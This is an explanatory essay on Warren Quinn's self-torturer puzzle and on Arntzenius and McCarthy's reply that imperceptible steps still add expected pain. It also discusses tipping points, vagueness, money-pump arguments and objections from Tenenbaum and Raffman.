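# Arntzenius and McCarthy on the self-torturer and group beneficence

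## What is the self-torturer puzzle, and what did Quinn conclude from it?

The puzzle of the self-torturer is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses. The American philosopher Warren Quinn introduced it in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man earns money by accepting a long series of increases in an electric current running through his body. Each increase is too small for him to feel, so each seems harmless, yet the whole series leaves him in terrible pain. Quinn thought that the man could reasonably want each increase, and that the standard theory of rational choice had no good account of what he should do. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence*, replied that the increases only seem harmless. They applied the same reply to moral puzzles about group beneficence, the help or harm that many people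 do together when each person's act makes only a tiny difference to anyone.

### The device and the preferences

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the reprint in Quinn's collected papers, opens by describing a man, the self-torturer, who wears a portable medical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. The dial starts at 0. At the start of each week he may freely try out and compare different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then chooses whether to stay there or go up by one setting. He may never go back down. Each step up earns him $10,000.

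A man who takes every step needs a thousand weeks, a little over nineteen years, and finishes with $10 million. By then he would gladly return all of it to have the device off. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, thinks a thousand imperceptible increases could make him that much worse off, because the pain is constant and lasts for the rest of his life. It need not be especially intense at any one moment to ruin the years he has left. Retellings vary the details. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, raise the payment to $100,000 a step and allow increases that the wearer can just barely feel.

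The man compares packages, each made up of a setting and the money he has earned on the way to it. He prefers each package to the one before it, from 1 over 0 up to 1,000 over 999, because he feels no worse and is $10,000 richer. These are his stepwise preferences. But he also prefers package 0 to package 1,000.

Preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The self-torturer's preferences are not transitive. If they were, preferring setting 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 would commit him to preferring 2 to 0. Since he also prefers 3 to 2, he would have to prefer 3 to 0, and so on until he had to prefer 1,000 to 0. But he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are cyclic, meaning that he prefers each setting to the one before it but also prefers the first to the last.

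Standard rational choice theory cannot accommodate a loop. It represents a person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to every option and gives the higher number to whichever option the person prefers. Write u(n) for the number that goes with setting n and its money. The stepwise preferences require

u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < … < u(999) < u(1,000),

and the preference for the start over the end requires u(1,000) < u(0). Together these make u(0) smaller than itself. No choice of numbers avoids this, however large the payments or small the pains. The contradiction does depend on every link in the chain, though. If the man lacked just one of his thousand stepwise preferences, and preferred setting 400 to 401, say, a utility function could represent all the rest.

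When outcomes are uncertain, the theory ranks options by expected utility, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin toss between an outcome worth 10 and one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. A person with cyclic preferences has no utilities to average, so the theory implies only that he is irrational.

The self-torturer also cannot choose the setting he likes best, because for every setting there is another he prefers. At any setting below 1,000 he prefers the next one up, and at 1,000 he prefers 0.

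### Why the preferences look ordinary

Tenenbaum and Raffman grant that the theory is consistent and that its defenders can simply call the self-torturer irrational. The difficulty, they say, is that he does not seem irrational. He appears to have the same preferences as most people, who prefer more money to less and would refuse any sum in exchange for prolonged torture.

Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) reproduces his comparisons, the first of which is eating. One more bite gives pleasure and doesn't make a person look fatter, but very many bites do. He suggests the same may hold for puffs of smoking and lung cancer, and for "pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives". White adds the example of a doughnut shop on his walk to the train. One doughnut makes practically no difference to his weight, health or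 bank account, however many he has already eaten or will go on to eat.

In everyday cases, a smoker may be addicted and a man who means to diet may be weak-willed, which would explain the outcome without any puzzle. Quinn rules out these explanations for the self-torturer. As Portmore (2018) summarizes the stipulations in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, the self-torturer has all the willpower he needs to stop, knows all the relevant facts, and will always do what reason requires of him. If he ends up at 1,000, the fault has to lie in his preferences or in the rule by which he acts on them.

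Quinn also leaves the self-torturer's preferences vague at the middle settings. The man is sure that 0 is better than 1,000, but no test would identify the first setting he likes less than 0, or even the first at which he becomes unsure. The case therefore resembles the sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand loses one grain at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. Tenenbaum and Raffman think the resemblance is misleading. If the self-torturer only had to say where bearable pain ends and unbearable pain begins, they say, he would face an ordinary problem of vagueness. But at every step he has to decide whether a particular payment makes up for a particular increase, and this decision is what challenges his rationality.

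### Settings that he cannot tell apart

The case for the stepwise preferences relies on the claim that neighbouring settings are indiscriminable, meaning that the man cannot tell them apart by comparing them directly. Indiscriminability is not transitive. Suppose he notices a difference only between settings at least ten steps apart. Then he cannot tell 0 from 9 or 9 from 18, but he can tell 0 from 18. Any instrument of limited precision behaves this way. A kitchen scale that registers only differences of ten grams or more will not detect the addition of a single spoonful of sugar, but it will detect a whole bowl of it.

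Feeling exactly the same, however, is transitive. If 0 feels exactly like 9, and 9 exactly like 18, then 0 feels exactly like 18. So if every setting felt exactly like the next, 1,000 would feel like 0, and there would be no torture. The man's failure to tell two neighbouring settings apart therefore isn't always enough to show that they feel the same to him.

He may also be able to tell adjacent settings apart indirectly. With the same made-up numbers, he cannot distinguish 0 from 1 by comparing them directly. However, he can distinguish 10 from 0, which is ten steps away, but he cannot distinguish 10 from 1, which is nine steps away. He can therefore tell 0 and 1 apart by comparing each with 10. Philosophers call this triangulation, and the weekly free trial lets the self-torturer do it.

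Quinn saw that this could spoil his example. If the man can establish by triangulation that setting 1 differs from setting 0, he has some reason to suspect that he gives something up for the $10,000 when he moves up. Quinn answers that whether such triangulation is possible ought to be an open empirical question. If some increases are just small enough to escape direct comparison, still smaller ones might escape triangulation as well, and he adds, in a passage Tenenbaum and Raffman quote, "And I want such a case." They reply that a series made up entirely of such steps is logically impossible.

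### Quinn's planned stopping point

Almost everyone would give the self-torturer the same rough advice: go up for a while, make a good deal of money, and stop before the pain gets bad. White observes that this advice is easy to give. A theory of rationality also has to explain what is wrong with going all the way to 1,000, even though each step looked sensible, and how stopping earlier can be reasonable, even though the next step still looks sensible.

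Portmore shows that the obvious reasoning leads to a contradiction even in the first week. The man could go up to 1 and stop there, and he would rather do that than stay at 0, so it seems that he ought to go up. The same reasoning applies at every later setting, so a man who always does what he ought will go up every week until he reaches 1,000. But he prefers 0 to 1,000, so it seems that he ought never to have started. Both conclusions rest only on his own preferences.

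Quinn wanted to know how the self-torturer should act given the preferences he has, even though they form a loop. He did not tell the man to get better preferences, because he was working with an instrumental conception of rationality, on which reason serves a person's preferences and does not judge them. Instead, he advised that the man choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, rather than decide afresh each week.

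To find that point, the man sets aside the full series of settings and considers a coarser one, such as every hundredth setting, in which each setting feels plainly different from its neighbours. The move from 0 to 100 might bring $1 million and a faint tingle. From 300 to 400 he might get another million and an ache that he notices all day, and from 600 to 700 another million and pain that keeps him awake. Each time, he weighs pain he can feel against money, and he has no reason to end up with preferences that form a loop. Futility Closet describes his evaluations as transitive only at a large scale. If he prefers 0 to 500 and 500 to 1,000, he will also prefer 0 to 1,000, whereas preferring 51 to 4 and 103 to 51 does not guarantee that he prefers 103 to 4. He can therefore rank the eleven options in the coarse series from best to worst. Suppose the best is 300, with $3 million.

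The choice of 300 is somewhat arbitrary. If the series had used every ninetieth setting, it could not have included 300, and he might have stopped at 270 or 360. White, discussing plans of this kind in general, suggests that perhaps the best anyone can do is tell the man to pick a setting more or less at random from an acceptable range. This does little harm to Quinn's proposal, which requires the stopping point to be reasonable but not uniquely correct.

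The harder part comes when the man reaches 300. He would rather go on to 301, since he would get another $10,000 and feel no difference. Quinn restricts the usual rule that it is sensible to drop a plan once something else would clearly serve you better. In a sentence that White quotes, he holds that a reasonable strategy still binds if it "correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences)". The self-torturer knew in the first week that at 300 he would want to go on to 301, so wanting it now gives him no reason to reconsider. He could properly revise the plan if it had failed to anticipate something, such as an illness that made the current hurt more or a debt that made the money more urgent.

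Quinn saw the man's reason to keep to his plan as something close to a duty. An instrumental reason ordinarily depends on what a person will get by acting on it. At 300, everything the man stands to get favors going up. His reason to stop comes from the past, when he adopted a sound plan, and nothing unforeseen has happened since. A promise works in much the same way, since someone who has made one is not free to break it merely because breaking it would now suit her slightly better. Such a requirement is surprising in a theory on which reason only serves preferences, because the man must pass up an available option that he prefers, all things considered. White, and Tenenbaum and Raffman, doubt that a plan can provide so strong a reason.

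Other critics of Quinn question the preferences that he took as given when he asked what the man should do. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, reduces the argument against the standard theory to two premises: that it is rational to prefer each setting to the one before it, all the way up, and that it is rational to prefer 0 to 1,000. The second is hard to deny. Arntzenius and McCarthy reject the first, as does Budolfson when he speaks for the standard theory. They ask whether another $10,000 is really worth what the next step adds at every one of the thousand steps. If even one of the stepwise preferences failed, the loop would break, and the man would not need a plan that binds him against his own wishes.

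## How do Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that some step is not worth taking?

The self-torturer raises the setting each week because he believes that the next one will not feel any worse. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he has no good grounds for this belief, and they change Quinn's story a little to show how he could test it. In their version, which Tenenbaum and Raffman describe in slightly simplified form, the man tries the settings in different orders. Each time, he describes what he feels in terms such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". At the end of the trial, he receives a report of how often he used each description at each setting.

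The varying order matters because comparing two neighbouring settings side by side may be a poor way to find a difference between them. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, quotes a suggestion by Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore, who defend a similar reply to Quinn, that how a current feels may depend on the current before it. A man who goes from 400 to 401 may notice no change, even though he would find 401 painful slightly more often than 400 if he came to each from many different settings.

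### What the frequencies show

Two settings have the same frequencies when the man uses every description equally often at both. This relation is transitive, unlike being unable to tell settings apart, so if every setting had the same frequencies as its neighbour, 1,000 would have the same frequencies as 0. But the man always calls 0 "not painful" and never says that of 1,000, so some neighbouring settings must differ. His use of "not painful" falls from 100 percent to zero over a thousand steps, an average of a tenth of a percentage point per step, so at least one step must lower it by at least that much. Dividing the series into smaller steps makes the differences smaller but cannot remove them all.

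In Tenenbaum and Raffman's example, the man calls one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time. At the next setting the figures are 96 and 4 percent. Even if he tried each setting a thousand times, chance alone would usually produce a bigger difference between two settings that were really the same. He would need something like a hundred thousand trials of each to detect the difference reliably. The thought experiment can allow him that many trials. In any case, he does not have to find a particular pair of adjacent settings that differ, because he knows from the two ends of the series that there is one.

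Arntzenius and McCarthy hold that he would be unreasonable not to treat the difference as evidence about his pain. He should conclude that the higher setting has more expected pain, meaning the average badness of the pain there, weighted by how probable each level of pain is. Suppose slight pain has a badness of 10 and moderate pain a badness of 110. Then the expected pain is

0.963 × 10 + 0.037 × 110 = 13.7 at the lower setting, and

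0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 110 = 14.0 at the higher one.

The step adds 0.3, although he cannot feel it when he goes directly from one setting to the other.

Tenenbaum and Raffman give a related proof in a note. It rules out the case that Quinn said he wanted, in which no step is detectable even by triangulation. Suppose triangulation never works. Then if the self-torturer cannot tell a setting from 1, he cannot tell it from 2 either, since 1 and 2 are neighbours. He cannot tell 0 from 1, so he cannot tell 0 from 2. Since 2 and 3 are neighbours, he cannot tell 0 from 3 either, and so on up to 1,000. But he can easily tell 0 from 1,000, so triangulation must work for at least one pair of neighbours, however small the steps are.

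### From a cost to a bad bargain

So far the argument shows only that some steps increase the man's expected pain, not that any of them increases it enough to outweigh the $10,000. A man who learned that the next setting would add 0.3 to his expected pain might happily take the money.

Arntzenius and McCarthy get the stronger conclusion by combining this cost with his preference for 0 over 1,000. Let u(n) again stand for the utility of setting n together with the money he has earned by then. Each step raises this total by the value of the payment, m, and lowers it by the cost of the added expected pain, c. Over the whole series,

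u(1,000) − u(0) = (m₁ − c₁) + (m₂ − c₂) + … + (m₁₀₀₀ − c₁₀₀₀).

If every step raised the total, every bracket would be positive, and setting 1,000 would be better than setting 0. But the self-torturer prefers setting 0, so the sum is negative and at least one bracket must be negative. The tipping point is the first setting at which the next payment no longer makes up for the added expected pain, and he should stop there.

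Averages lead to the same result. Chappell (2016), in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer*, imagines that a hundred increases in pain are together not worth a hundred payments. On average, then, one increase is not worth one payment. If all the steps are alike, none is worth taking. If the early steps are more worthwhile, because the first payments matter more or the first pains matter less, then at least the hundredth is not worth taking. In a follow-up, Chappell (2016), in *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value*, replaces the money with a daily burst of euphoria that is always equally good. He argues that if a thousand bursts are not worth the lasting pain that comes with them, neither is one, so the man should never turn the dial. A commenter objected that pleasure may also lose value with repetition. In that case some early steps would be worth taking, but still not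 every step.

Both arguments assume that we can add up a total for each of the man's options and compare these totals. Only transitive preferences have such totals, and Quinn's example is supposed to make us doubt that rational preferences must be transitive. Joe Rachiele raised this objection in the comments on Chappell's earlier post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011). He suggested that Quinn could take the example to show that "better than" is not transitive. Chappell replied that the man ought to care how painful a setting is, and that painfulness is transitive even though noticeable difference is not.

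This reply is not quite complete. A man could know the exact pain and money at every setting and still follow the rule of taking the money when two settings differ by only a little pain and avoiding the pain when they differ by a lot. His preferences would still form a loop. The frequency test cannot show that this rule is contradictory, but it does remove the most obvious reason for following it. Ignoring a small difference made sense when the man thought there was no difference. Once he has read the report, following the rule would mean counting each increase as nothing but the thousand increases together as unbearable.

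Tenenbaum and Raffman offer the self-torturer another reason. He may have a project of living a relatively pain-free life, and no single step seems to defeat it. Chappell finds it hard to believe that anyone should care about pain in this way. Suppose a life clearly stops being relatively pain-free somewhere between 20 and 25 points of pain. A man who cared about the category might mind going from 19 to 25 more than going from 0 to 19, though going from 0 to 19 adds three times as much pain. Chappell's example suggests that the project is a poor guide to how bad pain is, but it doesn't settle whether a rational person could have it.

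Voorhoeve and Binmore attribute the stepwise preferences to a familiar bias in how people judge small differences. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this, because people usually correct such a bias once someone points it out, whereas the self-torturer's preferences still seem right, or at least hard to revise, after he has seen where they lead. They add that his preferences are not estimates of some further fact, so a bias has nothing to distort. The frequency test counts against this last claim, because his preference for the next setting depends partly on an estimate, namely his belief that it won't hurt more.

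### What the man cares about

A critic may accept the frequencies but deny that they matter to the man, since perhaps he cares at each stage only about how he feels right now. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that he might describe two settings differently on other occasions even if he feels no difference between them now.

Spiekermann makes a similar point against the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Kagan argues that the victim of a slowly rising current must at some setting change his answer to "are you in pain?", and infers that this setting must feel different from the one before. Spiekermann thinks the inference fails. The victim can say at one step that he is not in pain, and at the next that he is, although it feels just like the last step. Neither answer has to be a mistake, because "is experienced as equally harmful as" need not be transitive. Spiekermann credits Arntzenius and McCarthy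 with an earlier, probabilistic version of this kind of argument.

The objection is weaker against the self-torturer than it would be against someone choosing how to spend the next minute. He is choosing a setting for the rest of his life, and he will feel it in all sorts of circumstances, many of them unlike a side-by-side comparison. Suppose he has forty years to live and the frequencies from the trial carry over to ordinary life. In the example above, the extra 0.3 percentage points come to about 44 days of moderate rather than slight pain. He might reasonably accept those days for $10,000, but not on the ground that they are nothing. Chappell, answering a comment on his 2011 post, likewise says that an increase nobody can discern may still be large given its duration.

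Spiekermann himself allows that measurement can correct our perceptions. If he cuts a piece of butter in half and the halves feel equally heavy, he does not insist that they are when a precise scale can settle the matter. He also grants that it makes sense for the self-torturer to revise his preferences on reflection, since otherwise his choices will lead him to what is worst for him.

### Steps he can feel

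Tenenbaum and Raffman also argue that the puzzle does not need imperceptible steps. Most people would accept a large sum for a slight but noticeable pain, and would still refuse any sum for lasting agony. Showing that the steps have hidden harms does not help solve this version, since the man already knows that each step hurts a little more.

Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that each extra payment is worth less to the self-torturer as he gets richer. Suppose that equal percentage increases in wealth are equally valuable to him and that he starts with $100,000. The first $10,000 makes him 10 percent richer. After 500 steps he has $5.1 million, and the next $10,000 adds only about 0.2 percent. At some point, they argue, he will prefer avoiding even a very slight increase in pain to receiving another $10,000.

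Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the payments can grow, provided that reaching unbearable pain does not take an extremely large number of steps. This condition matters because payments that made the same man 10 percent richer at every step would bring his wealth to about $19 trillion after only 200 steps. But a short series of perceptible steps would avoid this difficulty.

Increasing the payments does not make every step worth taking if each of the self-torturer's options has a total utility. Tenenbaum and Raffman stipulate that above some setting no amount of money makes up for the pain. Suppose the pain at setting 1,000 lowers his utility by 500 units. Then no amount of money is worth 500 units to him, so a thousand payments of any size are worth less than half a unit each on average. The added pain lowers his utility by an average of half a unit per step, so at least one payment must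 be worth less than the pain that comes with it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also say there is no guarantee that the self-torturer will reach the tipping point before the setting at which he would return all his money to be back at 0. On the standard theory he must, because his total cannot fall below its starting value unless some earlier step has lowered it. To maintain their objection, they have to deny that his options have totals of this kind, and they go on to do so.

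### Where the tipping point lies

It is hard to believe in an exact tipping point. If it lies at 412, the man should accept $10,000 to go from 411 to 412 but refuse the same sum to go from 412 to 413, though he would struggle to tell the two steps apart. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that the theory could allow a range of settings at which he is indifferent between going up and staying, but that range must have a first and a last setting, which are no easier to believe in. They find it especially odd that he should have to refuse the money even if it were the only offer he ever received.

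In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson (2016) attributes the difficulty to vagueness, not to the theory of rational choice. Almost all philosophers reject the sorites paradox's plausible-sounding claim that a single grain never makes the difference between a heap and something less. Elson finds a similar claim in the self-torturer's reasoning and calls it Torturer-Tolerance: if one setting does not give him the most utility, neither does the next. Since setting 0 does not give him the most utility, Torturer-Tolerance implies that no setting does. But if his 1,001 options have utilities, at least one must have the highest.

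He illustrates the mistake with a shepherd, adapted from an example by Richard Tuck. The shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, before nightfall. Removing one stone never seems to stop a pile from being a cairn, so he keeps putting off the work and ends the day with nothing. In a precise version of the case, a cairn needs fifteen stones, each takes half an hour to move, and there are ten hours until dark. The shepherd can rest for five half-hours, but if he rests for a sixth he will not finish. If "cairn" is vague, it is harder to say when he must start, but it is still false that he can always wait.

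Tenenbaum and Raffman set the sorites aside because the self-torturer has to weigh pain against money. Elson replies that this comparison can itself be vague. He gives a precise model in which the money is worth 5 units per setting and the pain at setting n subtracts about 1.333ⁿ units, so the total is u(n) = 5n − 1.333ⁿ.

| Setting | Value of money | Cost of pain | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
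| 9 | 45 | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.6 | 31.4 |
| 15 | 75 | 74.6 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 80 | 99.4 | −19.4 |

The best setting is 10. Going from 9 to 10 adds 5 units of money and 4.4 units of pain, while going from 10 to 11 adds another 5 units of money but 5.9 of pain. The total becomes negative just after 15. Elson chose the numbers for convenience, but they show that a tipping point does not depend on the falling value of money. Every payment here is worth the same, and the man should still stop because the pain grows by more with each step.

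The model may also explain why no setting looks like the tipping point. The totals at 9, 10 and 11 are within one unit of each other, so a man who stopped one setting too early or too late would lose very little. Andersson and Werkmäster (2026), in *Resilience and Sorites in the Normative Domain and Beyond*, argue that a sharp cut-off may result from a gradual decline in what they call resilience. This would make precise boundaries less surprising. Elson's model has a similar decline. At setting 5 the next step would still be worth taking if its pain were three times as bad, but at 9 it would not be if its pain were about 13 percent worse.

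Real preferences are less exact than the model, so Elson expects a range of settings where it is unclear whether the next payment is worth the pain. On one view of vagueness, a best setting exists but the man cannot know which it is, while on another, there is no fact about which is best. Either way, he should go up until he reaches the range and then pick a place to stop. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), Elson says he would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, and that stopping at £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable.

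He does not claim to have solved the version with truly imperceptible steps. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, he says, it is hard to see how anyone could justify turning down $10,000 to avoid an increase that nobody can feel. Similarly, Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that, for harms that many people cause together, the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold, but not necessarily one that anyone could perceive. The step that the self-torturer should refuse must at least change the frequencies, since a step that added no expected pain would give him no reason to turn down the money. But he might not feel the difference when he takes it.

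## What does the reply add to money pumps and other coherence arguments?

Decision theorists have an older argument against cyclic preferences that doesn't depend on information about pain. It is a coherence argument, an argument that preferences must satisfy some axiom because violating it leads to a sure loss or a similar defect. Here the loss comes from a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave the agent with the original option and less money.

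Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first example of a money pump, from 1955. A scholar has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, which pays a lot more, so he pays the dean $20 to switch contracts. He then pays another $20 to switch to an associate professorship at $5,500, which he prefers because it has more prestige for slightly less money. But he prefers the full professorship to that for the same reason, so he pays a third $20 and ends up with his original contract, $60 poorer. Like the self-torturer, he overlooks small differences but not large ones.

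### Pumping the self-torturer

The self-torturer goes through most of the cycle by following his own preferences. He starts at 0 and accepts a thousand payments, reaching setting 1,000 with $10 million. Suppose someone then offers to turn the device off for $10,000,001. He would gladly accept, and would be back at 0 with a dollar less than he started with, after nineteen years of growing pain. Since he would still prefer 1 to 0, he would be willing to start again.

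Quinn's device does not let the man go back down, so the money pump needs an added final offer that does. Tenenbaum and Raffman include that condition when they describe the loop. They find it hard to deny that a person who would go round it and start again is irrational, even if cyclic preferences are sometimes acceptable. Quinn's original character never receives such an offer, so applying the argument to him requires a further principle. Gustafsson proposes that if preferences would force a person to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

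Portmore cites page 131 of Arntzenius and McCarthy's paper as an example of the charge that the self-torturer's preferences are irrational because they make him a money pump. Quinn knew the charge and answered that telling the man to get new preferences is a kind of bad faith, since the man wants to know how to act on the ones he has. That is a fair complaint about the advice, but it doesn't defend the preferences, because the man may need advice only because something is wrong with them.

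### Seeing the loss coming

A more damaging objection is that a sensible person would notice where the trades were leading. If the exploiter keeps the later offers secret, the self-torturer's losses don't show that he is irrational, because the exploiter knows more than he does. If the self-torturer knows all the offers in advance, he can use backward induction, working out what he would choose at the end, then just before that, and so on back to the present.

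Suppose 600 is the highest setting he would rather keep than pay to return to 0. From any higher setting, he would continue to 1,000, where he can pay to return. At 600, he can see that one more step would lead to his being back at 0 and a dollar poorer, so he stays where he is. He might stop sooner, but in either case he never reaches 1,000 or pays the dollar.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that works on people who reason in this way. It is easiest to follow with a case from Gustafsson's book. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, she prefers the one with less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. She has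 a cup with one lump and knows that she will get up to three offers:

1. She may pay a small sum to keep her cup, which ends the trading.
2. If she refuses, she may swap it for a cup with two lumps, which also ends the trading.
3. If she refuses again, she may swap it for a cup with three lumps or keep what she has.

At the third offer, she would choose three lumps over one. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with three lumps, and she would rather take two. Refusing the first would leave her with two, and she would rather have one, even at a small cost. So in this case her foresight leads her to pay for a cup that she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

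Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show how to extend the pump to longer loops. For the self-torturer, it would begin with an offer to leave him at 0 for good in exchange for a dollar. If he refused, the exploiter would offer him setting 1,000 with $10 million, then 999 with $9.99 million, and so on down to setting 1 with $10,000. Any acceptance would be final. At the last offer he would take 1 over 0, so at the offer before it he would be choosing between 2 and 1, and would take 2. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, so he would accept setting 1,000 when it was offered. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to a life of torture, and he would pay the dollar to avoid it. Yet he would much rather have one of the later offers, setting 300 with $3 million, than stay at 0.

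Rabinowicz had published a pump for people with foresight twenty years earlier, but it relied on the doubtful assumption that the victim would go on trusting her own good sense even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. The newer pump needs a weaker assumption, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Suppose the coffee drinker could rationally refuse the first two offers. She would then still be rational at the third, and would take three lumps. But if she could foresee that, refusing two lumps was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. So if refusing the first offer is rational, she will take two lumps at the second. But she would rather have paid to keep one, so refusing the first offer was also a mistake.

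### Can a plan stop the pump?

Quinn's self-torturer can also defend himself by planning to refuse every offer until the exploiter reaches 300, and then accept. But just before that, the exploiter offers 301, which he prefers to 300. To hold out for 300, he needs resolute choice, which means keeping to an earlier plan despite now preferring to depart from it.

Gustafsson examines six versions of this idea and rejects them all. In the simplest version, which is also the closest to Quinn's, the man follows his plan although, all things considered, he would rather not. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. The man may have had an excellent reason to adopt the plan, since having it was better than having none. But when the exploiter offers 301, the man's alternative to following the plan is now to take 301, which he considers better.

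Other versions try to remove the conflict. In one, adopting the plan changes the man's preferences, so he is no longer tempted by 301. He then escapes the pump by giving up the preferences it was supposed to discredit, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the argument. In another, the plan makes him unable to accept 301. But people can break their plans, and a way of binding himself would be an extra option that the original case doesn't include. In a third, he cares about keeping to his plans, so 301 with a broken plan is worse for him than 300 with a kept one. Gustafsson asks why he should care about that for its own sake once his reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed.

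Michael Bratman offers a forward-looking reason for the man to keep to his plan: if he abandons it, he will probably slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for a rational person to expect the slide. Someone who planned to stop at 25 might go on to 26, find it acceptable, and stop there.

White finds a different fault with plans. A self-torturer who never makes one may assume that he will stop before the pain gets too bad, take the money every week, and end up at 1,000. He has broken no rule about revising plans, because he had none, yet he has surely gone wrong. Failing to plan doesn't explain his mistake, since another man without a plan might still stop in time. White concludes that we should judge the self-torturer by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted them.

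This avoids part of Gustafsson's criticism, because the man's reason to stop is no longer just that he once made a decision. But Gustafsson's pumps also assume what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point. White disagrees, holding that earlier choices can limit what it is rational to do now, even when the options ahead are the same. Gustafsson's principle is attractive when the past has left only a memory. But a person who already doubts it, as Quinn did, will find little in the pump to change his mind.

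### Which preference is wrong?

Even a successful money pump shows only that the preferences are defective as a set. It would work equally well whichever preference in the loop was the bad one, and reversing any one of them would stop it. The self-torturer could protect himself by deciding that $10 million is worth a lifetime of agony. He would then go up to setting 1,000 and stay there, and no one could exploit him in this way.

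Arntzenius and McCarthy's argument rules out this repair. They keep the preference for 0 over 1,000 and trace the mistake to the stepwise preferences, where the man treated a difference he could not feel as no difference. Their argument also works within Quinn's rules, since it doesn't require an exploiter or a way to turn the dial back down.

It also partly answers Quinn's complaint about bad faith. A man who wants a drink because he thinks it is water will stop wanting it when he learns that it is bleach, without anyone telling him to acquire new values. Similarly, the report of how often the self-torturer called each setting painful gives him information that already matters to him, because he cares about pain and money.

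The money pump works only if the man's preferences stay fixed while he trades, he is willing to pay at least a little for whatever he prefers, and his past does not affect what it is rational to do next. The expected-pain argument requires none of these conditions, but it does require that the frequencies measure something he cares about and that the pain and money at each setting combine into a total.

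A money pump can help when someone rejects that second assumption. A man may know exactly how much each setting hurts and still ignore every small difference. The frequencies will not persuade him, because he has no false belief to correct, but a money pump might, because he is just as vulnerable to it.

### One offer and a thousand offers

Tenenbaum and Raffman think both arguments locate the fault in the wrong place. They propose a principle called Non-Segmentation, which says that a rational self-torturer who faces the whole series must stop before the end, but if she faced any one of the choices on its own, she could take the money, and perhaps would have to.

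Arntzenius and McCarthy illustrate this with Barry, who has chronic back pain. His pain is as bad as a self-torturer's would be at a setting where he might reasonably stop. Researchers offer Barry $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by less than he can notice. Many injections would leave him in agony, but he can trust the researchers to give him only one. Surely he may accept. Yet on the standard theory, a choice is worth the same whether it comes alone or in a series. If a self-torturer with that much pain should refuse another $100,000, it seems that Barry should too.

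A defender of expected utility can first point out that a self-torturer who has taken fifty payments of $100,000 already has $5 million, while Barry, with his back pain, has only his savings. An extra $100,000 is worth far more to Barry, so he can rationally take it when the self-torturer should refuse.

Tenenbaum and Raffman could give Barry $5 million as well. The theory must then treat Barry and the self-torturer alike, so a defender has to say that if one should refuse, the other should too. This is easier to accept when we notice that the totals are almost equal near the best setting, as they were in Elson's numerical model, so a person who takes one step too many loses hardly anything. Our sense that Barry is allowed to accept could come from how little it would matter if he were wrong. White, who accepts Non-Segmentation, thinks that denying it amounts to denying that there is a puzzle.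 Arntzenius and McCarthy would probably agree, since they think the puzzle comes from a mistake.

A second example is harder to explain by money alone. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer with amnesia. At each stage he has forgotten the earlier ones, thinks an accident caused his pain, and expects no further offers. If he ends up in agony, he seems unlucky, whereas the ordinary self-torturer seems foolish, even though both made the same choices. The puzzle is why remembering the earlier steps should make a difference.

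A defender of expected utility theory can answer that the two men have different evidence. The ordinary self-torturer knows from trying the settings that a thousand supposedly harmless steps lead to torture, so he knows that some of them are bad bargains. The amnesiac lacks this evidence, so he may turn down too little money or accept too much pain, but he does as well as he can with what he knows.

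### The smoker's identical choices

Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoking case removes the differences between steps. Many people think that no amount of smoking is worth an early death, yet each would happily smoke one more cigarette. Suppose first that smoke does cumulative damage. The next cigarette may then be worse than the last, and they allow that Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution might work, with a tipping point somewhere along the way.

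Suppose instead that each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation. Every choice is then the same as the one before, so whatever a person should do with the first cigarette, they should do with all the rest. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this too rigid, because they think someone can surely smoke a few cigarettes and then give up without being irrational. They add that the theory treats other small risks the same way, such as driving a short distance without strapping a child into a car seat.

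They are right that there is no tipping point here. But the central idea of Arntzenius and McCarthy's reply, that a small cost is still a cost, carries over. Let g be the value of the pleasure of one cigarette, L the badness of cancer, and p the risk from each cigarette. If N cigarettes are not worth their combined risk, then

N × g < L × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] ≤ N × p × L,

and dividing by N gives g < p × L. So one cigarette is not worth its risk either.

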